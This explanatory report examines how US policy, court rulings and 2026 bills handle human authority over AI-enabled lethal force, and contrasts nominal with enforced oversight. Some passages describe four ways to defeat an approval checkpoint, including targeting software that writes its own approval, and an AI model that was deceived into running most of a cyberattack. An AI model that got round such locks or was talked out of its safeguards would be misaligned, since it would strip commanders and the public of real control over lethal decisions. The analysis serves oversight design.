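# Human authority over lethal, nuclear and surveillance decisions involving AI: legal requirement or system property

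## Human control of weapons and AI: terms, US policy and the dispute of 2026

Militaries use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, rank them and steer munitions toward them, and some weapons can select their own targets. The US Defense Department says that people remain in charge of lethal force, and in 2026 Congress has been working on bills that would make this a legal requirement. A statute may require an officer to decide, and make that officer answerable afterwards, while the weapon remains able to fire without the decision. Engineers may also build the weapon so that it cannot fire until the officer acts. The words "a human must decide" fit both arrangements, so a reader also needs to know what makes them true in a given system, which could be a hardware lock, a software check, a standing order, a training course or perhaps nothing. The same ambiguity arises when AI helps to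 warn of a nuclear attack or to watch individuals.

### Who selects the target

Writers on the subject usually describe the human as in, on or out of the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, the system cannot engage a target until a person has selected or approved it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. If the person does nothing, perhaps because the radio link has dropped or they are looking at another screen, a weapon with a human in the loop holds its fire, while one with a human on the loop keeps operating unless it was designed to stop.

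The Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, classifies weapons by who selects the target. Its policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. This includes weapons with a human on the loop, which the directive calls "operator-supervised", even though the operator can override them. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may track and prioritize those targets, time the shot and home in by itself, but the operator has to select something particular, such as one formation of enemy tanks. If the operator chose only a model of tank and left the weapon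 to find examples, the weapon would be autonomous.

This line is less firm than it looks, because the definition depends on what a weapon "is intended" to do. The directive counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, including those that lock on only after launch. Crews use tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in view when the missile's seeker switches on. A person has therefore selected the target, but the assurance that the missile will hit only that target comes largely from how the crew launched it.

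The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where. A remotely operated drone, by contrast, may leave every targeting decision to its operator. Autonomous weapons are not defined by AI, and some contain none, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. There is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions.

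Software that only recommends belongs to neither class. It may rank buildings to bomb, but it does not fire on them. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so its review of autonomous weapons does not cover such a program on its own. Much of the present argument concerns these programs. Claude, Anthropic's language model, reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran, according to *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the Washington news outlet NOTUS. Early in that war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The article does not establish what part, if any, AI played in that error. On paper, a person is in the loop for every strike the software proposes, but at 1,000 attacks a day, or more than 40 an hour across the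 force, it is harder to say how much each person decided.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central sentence requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to have a design that will "allow" the people who command and operate it to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Such a design gives people the means to exercise judgment, but whether they do so depends on orders, training and circumstances. The sentence does not require the weapon to stay inert until someone has exercised that judgment.

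The directive works mainly by requiring a review of each new type of weapon. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it goes into operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. At the first stage, the reviewers verify that the design contains what commanders and operators need to exercise judgment. At the second, they look for a demonstration that the finished interfaces, doctrine and training also provide what is needed for that judgment.

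Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some operator-supervised weapons that fire at materiel targets, meaning objects rather than people. One such weapon is a ship's defensive system that intercepts missiles arriving too fast or in too great a number for a crew to handle one by one. The exemption also covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets and autonomous systems that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to such targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

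Testing applies more widely, to semi-autonomous weapons too. The department must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt, and test again when later changes might degrade a safety feature. Testing must establish, among other things, that the weapon should complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints that match the commander's intentions, and that if it cannot, it should break off or obtain further input from the operator. This comes close to a built-in limit on the machine, which an engineer could implement and a tester could check. But within those constraints, an autonomous weapon may select one target after another without anyone approving any of them.

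The Congressional Research Service interprets the directive the same way in its *Defense Primer* (2026). It describes human judgment as broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ a weapon. A person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The directive does not require a human in the loop. The primer also states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, correcting a number of news reports.

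Defense officials have described the policy in stronger terms than its text supports. One told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". In the usual sense of "in the loop", that is wrong, because the directive has an approval process for weapons that need no operator input after activation. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to activate the weapon. That would be accurate, but it is a much weaker assurance than most listeners would take from the phrase.

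Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who determines it. The point about who determines it is a little too strong, because the three reviewers do so for weapons that go through senior review, at least for design. But the level itself is unclear, because the reviewers have no published measure to apply and an outsider could not tell from the text whether they had judged correctly. Human Rights Watch also noticed that the 2023 revision replaced "shall", the usual word for a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the department had not intended to change the meaning.

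There is some recent evidence on how far such policies shape actual projects. Directive 3000.09 ties military AI to ethical principles from 2020, and in 2021 the Pentagon built on these in a memo with six tenets for responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the ten projects said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, also noted that the tenets rest on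 a memo and not on a department instruction, which makes them weaker than a directive. Still, the division that helps to teach them had filled only three of its ten authorized posts.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), an article by the privacy group EPIC. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of it every year after that. The update is to ensure that the military adopts AI systems "that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not mention the standard of appropriate levels of human judgment and contains no instruction to keep or drop it.

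The president wants AI systems to be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This definition does not require a person to approve an action beforehand. A person on the loop satisfies it, and on a generous reading, so does someone who reviews the results afterwards and adjusts the software. The memorandum also instructs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate these policies. Commanders and the heads of agencies remain responsible.

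The 90 days ran out in early September. News searches up to 5 December 2026 found no published replacement for the 2023 text, but the department may have issued one without announcing it, as it did in April 2026 when it approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to fire at. Bloomberg obtained that document, and its report appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. These passages are in a chapter about the future, so they do not prove that forces already work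 that way. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

People who know the directive well disagree about how much the rewrite matters. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the new version would contain. He told NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision to kill makes killing, and therefore going to war, easier. Michael Horowitz, a former official whose job was to update the directive under President Biden, is less worried because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. That is a reasonable ground for confidence about malfunctions, but it does not settle who decides when a weapon works perfectly. On that question, Horowitz thinks Congress could make a difference by writing the human role in decisions on force into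 law.

Meanwhile, the department is reorganizing to make more use of autonomous systems. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* places the move in the context of the drone war in Ukraine.

### Human judgment or human control

Many governments and campaigners abroad ask for "meaningful human control" instead of using the American phrase. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross also argues that humans must keep control over decisions to use force.

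A commander can exercise judgment once, before a weapon acts, whereas control suggests continuing influence over what the weapon does. The American term, "judgment", therefore allows for a missile-defense system that fires too fast for anyone to approve each shot, and Horowitz has said that he and his colleagues drafted the current directive to adapt to new technology. Supporters of control start from the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The Red Cross doubts that attackers can reliably do so with weapons whose effects are hard to predict and limit, a concern that Anews reports along with the campaigners' demands. Even a commander's careful judgment is worth less if the situation has changed by the time the weapon selects a target.

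Neither "meaningful" nor "appropriate" has an agreed definition, so states could adopt the stricter-sounding phrase and still build the same weapon. A designer given either phrase would have to ask whether the weapon must wait for a person, for which actions, and what it should do if no answer comes.

A treaty on autonomous weapons might have supplied the detail. Countries have discussed one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted binding rules concluded by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for treaty negotiations. At the convention's review conference in Geneva the following month, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama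 proposed formal negotiations on a binding text, and around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Because the convention works by consensus, the conference ended without a binding agreement.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could be that of a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement", and the Red Cross, which regretted a missed opportunity. Both views have some merit. The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible text before the conference and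 now have a mandate to finish it. But any one member can still block the result, and until states agree on an instrument, only the general law of war governs their use of these weapons.

### The break between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made the subject more prominent in the United States. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first company to put a leading AI model on the government's classified networks. It prohibited the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic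 Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work.

The Pentagon holds that the law and the chain of command set the limits on force, and that a supplier should not add its own. Its official told NOTUS that operators and their commanders are responsible for using AI tools lawfully, and that this responsibility does not lie "within the software itself". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not agree because he feared that the military could use the company's products for mass surveillance or in autonomous armed drones. In court the company argued that the government was punishing it for its views and misusing a national security law. Both sides could claim to favor human responsibility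 and still disagree, because "all lawful use" allows anything the law allows, and US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

Anthropic sued twice because the government had relied on two statutes, and the courts have split. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, set aside the first designation. She found that the statute behind it, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, did not cover a company enforcing contract terms in good faith. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, on which that designation rested, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks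 is manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the act does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

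The September ruling rests on a narrow factual basis. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. If the ruling stands, a supplier that trains a model to refuse certain uses, even use in fully autonomous weapons, risks exclusion from defense work. Together with NSPM-11, the ruling leaves the government to decide whether a military system contains any such barrier.

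Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Judge Lin's decision remains in effect, but it does not help Anthropic much while the other designation stands.

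Neither court had to decide whether a machine may choose whom to kill. The Pentagon's only limit on its use of AI is that it be "lawful", so that question is left to Congress. The Senate's draft of the annual defense bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The senators took that phrase from the Pentagon, and their draft does not specify what such judgment would involve.

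## Nominal and enforced human oversight

The Senate's draft would also have commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). A contractor might try to meet that wording by naming a responsible commander in the manual, training that officer and providing a screen to monitor the weapon, but the weapon could still fire while the officer was asleep. Another contractor might prevent this by putting a lock on the firing circuit that only the officer can release.

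Oversight is nominal when a rule or a screen identifies a responsible person but nothing ensures that their judgment determines the outcome. It is enforced when engineers have built the system so that the action cannot happen without a specific human act. Under either kind, the quality of the decision depends on substantive judgment, meaning that the person deciding had the information, the time and the freedom to refuse.

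### Taking away the human's act

Human oversight of an action is enforced if the action would not happen without the human's act, and nominal if it would happen anyway. For example, if a missile launches even when no officer presses the button, oversight of that launch was nominal, whatever duties the manual assigns to the officer.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses the same idea to sharpen the distinction between "in" and "on" the loop. A person is in the loop only if no course of events can produce an effective output without that person's contribution. The paper compares an approval requirement to a gate and a power to intervene to a switch. An older scale of automation treats the change from one to the other as just one more step toward autonomy. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited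 time to veto before it acts by itself.

On this definition, a mandatory sign-off is a gate even when it has become routine, but a supervisor who watches closely and decides not to intervene is not, because the output would have followed without the supervisor. Such supervision is still useful, since the supervisor would have stopped a faulty output.

The test can only be applied to a specific action. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. In an emergency, the same car brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, though a person may have set the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. It is therefore pointless to ask whether the driver controls the car as a whole. The same is largely true of weapons, and much of the confusion about them arises because people have different actions in mind.

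It also matters whether a weapon's software or only the procedure for using it limits its autonomy. Tan points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". The drone maker Anduril has marketed its Altius, which can run a whole mission by itself, as having an operator "on the loop". Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target. Tan attributes this to both system design and standard operating procedure. Removing a restraint built into the software requires rewriting the software, while a new order is enough to remove one that exists only in procedure.

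### A required button and a careful supervisor

Enforcement and judgment vary independently, so there are four possible combinations.

| | The person exercises substantive judgment | The person does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforced:** no strike without the human act | An officer examines the target, has time to doubt it, and approves or refuses | An operator presses the required button for every target the software proposes |
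| **Not enforced:** the strike goes ahead by default | A careful supervisor spots the mistake but cannot stop the weapon in time | An officer's name is on the order and nobody is watching |

Engineers can move a system from the bottom row to the top, but they have much less influence over its column. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a risk, self-control (not being exhausted or drunk, for instance) and the motivation to do the job well. A lock on the trigger supplies the means. A good interface may help with knowledge, but fatigue and motivation depend largely on how the organization treats its people.

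An operator who presses the button every time is a required step in the process but a poor safeguard. Baum and Laux find this problem in European law. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a clerk who clicks "approve" all day could satisfy that wording. The EU's AI Act instead requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, which a well-prepared supervisor who can stop the system may provide better than the clerk. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* argues that human oversight in military use often meets the requirement in name while incentives, political pressure, opaque systems and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking) undermine it. Researchers have run experiments on how often people approve carelessly.

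The bottom left of the table also includes a more reassuring case, in which a commander may conscientiously decide every strike even though the weapon would fire without that decision. This can work for years, but it depends on every later commander doing the same, including those who are tired or under orders to hurry.

### Who can make the weapon fire

"Authority" is also ambiguous. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes nine kinds of power over a high-risk automated action. It uses "authority" for any power that changes which outcomes are possible, whether or not the power is legitimate, so legal authority in the ordinary sense has to be added to its list.

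In a drone strike on a truck, for example, the commander has legal authority, which is the right to order the strike and the liability for it. The rules of engagement may permit attacks on military vehicles in that valley, and Wu and colleagues call the power to decide what is permitted "authorization". An officer who agrees to strike this particular truck at this moment exercises approval. Someone else may hold a veto, the power to block the request. None of these people necessarily has execution authority, the paper's term for the technical ability to make the drone fire. A person or a program may have that ability without any permission.

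To determine who has execution authority over an action, Wu and colleagues first group components by who actually controls them. Two approvers whose accounts the same administrator can reset count as one group, because the administrator could supply both approvals. They then list every route to the action, including software updates, credential recovery and maintenance modes. For each route *w*, Req(*w*) is the set of groups whose cooperation it needs. A coalition *X* has execution authority over an action *a* exactly when Req(*w*) ⊆ *X* for at least one feasible route *w* to *a*, meaning that *X* contains every group the route requires.

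The worked example is a device that signs digital documents. One group, C, prepares the commands, and another, B, runs the checkpoint and the ordinary signing component. Signing by the normal route requires both groups. But a third group, A, can install maintenance firmware and sign without passing the checkpoint. The smallest sufficient coalitions are therefore {C, B} and {A}. A diagram of the normal workflow would show two-party control even though A can sign alone.

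If an officer's lock controlled a weapon's targeting software but not its maintenance contractor, the contractor could still fire without the officer's approval. The removal test therefore has to cover every way the weapon could be fired. Wu and colleagues list four ways to defeat a checkpoint: change its rule, supply everything it accepts as proof, disable it or go around it. The second is easy to overlook with AI. A lock that opens for a digital approval gives no protection against targeting software that can write the approval itself. A veto is also limited, because it blocks only the route on which it is placed.

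The method cannot discover a route that the analyst left out, and outsiders could hardly list the routes for a classified weapon. All three researchers work for Havenlon, a security company in Chengdu, and they apply the method to the company's own protocol. The protocol's ordinary route needs five independent groups, but replacing a certificate reduces the number to three. They leave open whether anyone could bypass the checkpoint in a deployed system. The researchers are candid about their company's product, and their result suggests how hard it would be to show that a lock on a weapon cannot be bypassed.

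### The case for building authority into the system

Burak Oktenli, who researches the governance of authority in autonomous systems, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that US policy "describes a requirement without supplying a mechanism". He wants the commander's authority to become an "enforceable condition on action". The argument behind this view is that the law requires human judgment over the use of force, but if a weapon can act without that judgment, the requirement is met only when people comply, and at machine speed they may not have time to. If this is right, only the design of the system can guarantee that judgment comes before force.

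Oktenli supports the argument with three gaps between a commander's authority and what an autonomous system does. The most direct is late review, in which a system acts by default and finishes before anyone can intervene. The system has then in practice acted without authority, and the commander must answer for a decision he or she never made. An enemy who knows this can plan around the supervision.

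Individually permissible actions can also combine to cause harm. An autonomous system may make hundreds of small decisions a minute about where to move, what to scan and what to open. A control that checks each action separately does not detect where the sequence is leading. This problem affects technical locks as well as human supervision, because a person whose approval is required for every step may approve them all without seeing the overall plan.

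The remaining gap is that an adversary can persuade a system to bypass its safeguards. In November 2025 an AI developer disclosed that a model had carried out most of a cyberattack on about 30 organizations. The attackers had deceived the model into treating the attack as an authorized defensive exercise. Because a model that misjudges its situation can also misjudge what it is allowed to do, Oktenli wants the binding check to be outside the model, so that it still applies when the model has been deceived.

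His other remedies are to have the system pause before a serious action and abort if no authorization arrives, and to require more human involvement as the stakes rise. He presents each remedy as the answer to one gap. The remedies work well for late review and for safeguards that an enemy can talk the system out of. They work less well for individually harmless steps, because grading each action by its stakes still means judging actions one at a time. This may not matter much for a missile strike, where the dangerous step comes last and is easy to recognize, but a cyber operation may have no such step. Whether these checks are necessary at all depends on the premises, each of which has met serious objections.

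### What the rules demand

The claim that the law demands human judgment overstates current US rules. Directive 3000.09 requires only that a design "allow" judgment. According to Tan, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment changes with the circumstances. Joseph Chapa writes in the magazine Providence that many officials assure audiences that policy always requires a human in the loop. He finds that commitment only in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where it covers only nuclear weapons.

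Congress could write a stronger requirement, but it is hard to draft. Under the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, a weapon's design must "require" a designated commander to exercise ultimate discretion, judgment and control. But under the section on pre-development review, officials need only verify that the design can "allow" the commander to do so. A weapon could therefore pass that part of the review and still violate the design requirement.

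The premise is stronger as a claim about the law of war. That law requires someone to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and a weapon's ability to wait for that judgment does not satisfy the duty if no one makes it. But the law does not specify when the judgment must be made. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) reports growing agreement in the UN talks that people may exercise their judgment before deployment, which could permit even lethal autonomous weapons. The paper holds that some minimum of human agency is necessary whichever standard states adopt.

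### Training, punishment and the trigger

An unenforced duty depends on compliance almost by definition, but the objection is that this has never been considered a defect. Armies have always applied the law of war through training, orders and courts-martial, and no lock on a rifle can distinguish a soldier from a civilian. The Department of Defense also relies on training and duty. It requires the services to certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment, and it requires anyone who authorizes or operates autonomous weapons to take appropriate care. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes meaningful human control as a property of a whole system of people and machines, across design, training, deployment and review, and on that view authority can be a "system property" without any technical lock.

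The law could focus on the soldier's choice because a rifle does not fire until someone pulls the trigger. An autonomous weapon removes that guarantee of a human choice, though the training and punishments remain in place. Landmines are the exception among older weapons because they explode without anyone deciding at that moment, and states wrote a special protocol for them. The threat of punishment still gives a commander a strong reason to think before switching an autonomous weapon on, but it cannot ensure that a person decides later, when the weapon picks a target the commander has never seen.

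Another objection is that militaries should not rely on a last-second lock. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that late human overrides are the least trustworthy way to fix an algorithm's errors in combat, because time is short and information is poor. DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, adds in *The End of the Loop* that "in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of the human's involvement and draws attention away from the people who shaped the decision earlier. DiNapoli would spread human control over several stages of development and use. These are good reasons to do more than install a lock, but weaker reasons to leave it out, since careful design does not stop a particular strike that nobody has approved.

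### When there is no time

The premise about speed holds for some weapons and fails for others. An incoming missile leaves no time for human review, but a building on a target list can usually wait. When software proposes targets faster than staff can examine them, the pressure comes from volume, and a commander could slow the pace. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that the difficulty with such software lies less in its design than in its use, because the quantity and tempo of the targeting data complicate compliance with the law.

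Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defense. Five seconds is enough time to press a button but probably not to question a target. A minimum window also leaves open whether the weapon fires or aborts if the human has not decided by the end of it, and therefore whether the human has only a short veto or must approve the engagement.

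The strongest reply to the argument from speed is that a person can approve attacks in advance. A commander who has set the area, the hours and the kinds of target has made a decision, and may have made it more calmly than an operator with five seconds to decide. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command" for a similar reason. It argues that building autonomous systems and then limiting them to meet human-control requirements is paradoxical.

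Advance approval weakens the case for a lock on every shot, but human control then depends entirely on the limits set in that approval. If the weapon can leave the area or continue after the deadline, the commander's approval is as nominal as that of an operator the weapon can ignore, so the limits themselves need a lock. How broad an approval can be before it becomes meaningless remains an open question, but the argument for a lock still holds where a weapon can finish acting before anyone could stop it. In that case, training and punishment cannot guarantee a human decision about the action. Only a lock can, either on the action itself or on limits that a person has set. Even a lock guarantees only a human act, which someone may perform without thinking.

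### A missile, a gun and a veto

Chapa uses the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991, to show the problem with describing a human as in or out of the loop. The pilot finds another aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a chosen volume of space, switches on its own radar, detects the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. Chapa says that whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws it. Specifying which action is being overseen removes most of this difficulty. The missile cannot launch without the pilot's act, so oversight of the launch is enforced, and the pilot may well have exercised substantive judgment about the target. The missile's final approach does not need the pilot. As with other fire-and-forget missiles, no human act at that stage confirms that the aircraft its radar finds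 is the one the pilot chose.

A ship's gun in automatic mode detects incoming missiles and fires at them without waiting for a person to approve each burst. If only the crew can switch on automatic mode, human oversight of that step is enforced, and the captain can first weigh the threat and check for friendly aircraft. The directive requires that operators of such supervised weapons be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but that ability may be of little use for the first few rounds against a missile seconds away.

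Hardly anyone proposes to change this. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would prohibit the general deployment of autonomous weapons but makes an exception for local defense such as missile interception, according to her office's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026). The gun shoots at objects close to the ship, and for a short time. Oktenli's rule of aborting when authorization is missing would be dangerous here, because a gun that waits for an unconscious sailor leaves the crew undefended. Inaction is the safe default only when not firing does less harm than firing by mistake.

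An operator who holds only a veto fails the removal test, since the strike goes ahead if that person is absent. With ten minutes' notice, a working radio link and a clear picture of the target, an alert operator might still stop most bad strikes, and would be a better safeguard than a colleague who approves everything. With two seconds' notice, the veto is nominal. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) describes the bill as requiring a "practical ability to override or terminate the system", which is sensible because it rules out the two-second veto. But an ability to override does not by itself make a strike depend on human approval.

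Engineers could replace the veto with a confirmation requirement, so that the weapon aborts unless the operator approves the strike. An enemy could then stop the strike by jamming the communications link, which is one reason militaries want weapons that can carry on alone. Schiff's bill takes a middle course by barring an uncrewed weapon that loses communications from selecting and engaging any target that an authorized operator had not already selected. That would address lost communications, but where the operator has only a veto, a strike would still go ahead if the link was working and the operator was looking at another screen.

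## What US statutes and bills require before lethal force is used

As of early December 2026, no US statute requires a person to approve a strike by an autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without Congress, and the statutes on the subject mostly require the Pentagon to report. The defense act for fiscal 2024 requires it to tell the congressional defense committees within 30 days if it changes the directive. The act for fiscal 2026 also requires it to notify Congress when it waives the directive's review of a weapon. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, says the 2026 act also provides for a steering committee of senior officials on advanced AI and a common framework for assessing the AI models the department uses.

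Six bills from 2026 would regulate lethal force more directly. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March. Four more Senate bills followed in early June: Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, Senator Schiff's HALO Act (the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act), and Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. In July, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Tom Barrett, a Republican, introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*.

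S.4784, the annual defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June, has the best chance of becoming law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the defense bill's provisions on autonomous weapons largely follow the Coons–Reed bill and include substantial parts of Kelly's.

### What each duty binds

These statutes and bills set requirements for how people act, how the weapon is designed, how it is reviewed before the military fields it, or how each engagement is conducted. If a requirement covers only people's conduct, the weapon can still fire when someone fails to follow the rule. Testers can check a design requirement before any war begins. Officials must complete a required review once for each type of weapon, perhaps years before a strike, whereas a requirement for each engagement applies to every target.

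| Text | People's conduct | Design of the weapon | Review before fielding | The single engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | No lethal force by autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | Only through the 2023 directive | Only through the 2023 directive | Nothing |
| Coons–Reed | Personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and consistently monitor weapons | Operators can detect unintended behavior and shut the weapon off | One under secretary verifies the weapon, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Nothing |
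| Schiff | A designated commander exercises "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" | The weapon cannot widen its own limits without "explicit human authorization" | Three senior officials verify the weapon jointly | A commander is accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements" |
| Gillibrand | An accountable decision-maker has the practical ability to stop the system | No autonomous weapons outside listed exceptions | A senior official approves in writing, and the secretary certifies excepted weapons | An operator selects the target or specific group, except for defensive and non-lethal systems |
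| Kelly | Commanders and operators train to supervise | The design "enables" ultimate human responsibility | The director of operational testing certifies the weapon | Nothing |
| House bill | "Human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for a decision to use the system to kill | Nothing | Nothing | For five years, a person verifies every target with a second source |
| S.4784, as Liang describes it | Personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Operators can supervise, intervene and take manual control | The directive's review becomes law | No approval reported |

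None of the six bills requires affirmative authorization (a positive act of approval) for each use of force. Neither Liang nor Bloomberg Law reports such a requirement in S.4784. The House bill, Gillibrand's bill and Schiff's bill each go partway toward requiring it.

### How near the bills come to approval of each strike

The House bill would require the secretary of defense to establish procedures that ensure human oversight, approval "or" a human in the loop, so approval is only one of three alternatives. A supervisor who watches and can intervene provides oversight, so the department could comply with a weapon that fires unless someone stops it. The clause also covers the decision to use the system, which an officer may make hours before the weapon finds a target.

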